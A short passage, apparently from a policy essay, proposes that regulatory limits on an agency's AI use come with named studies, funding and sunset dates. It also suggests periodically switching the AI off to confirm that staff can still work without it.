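Each limit also needs a named study, someone to pay for it and a date on which the limit ends unless the regulator finds a reason to renew it. A limit that only preserves the ability to reverse a change can last longer, but the regulator should check regularly that the change can still be reversed. At the agency, that could mean turning the AI off for a week each year to see whether the staff can still do the job.
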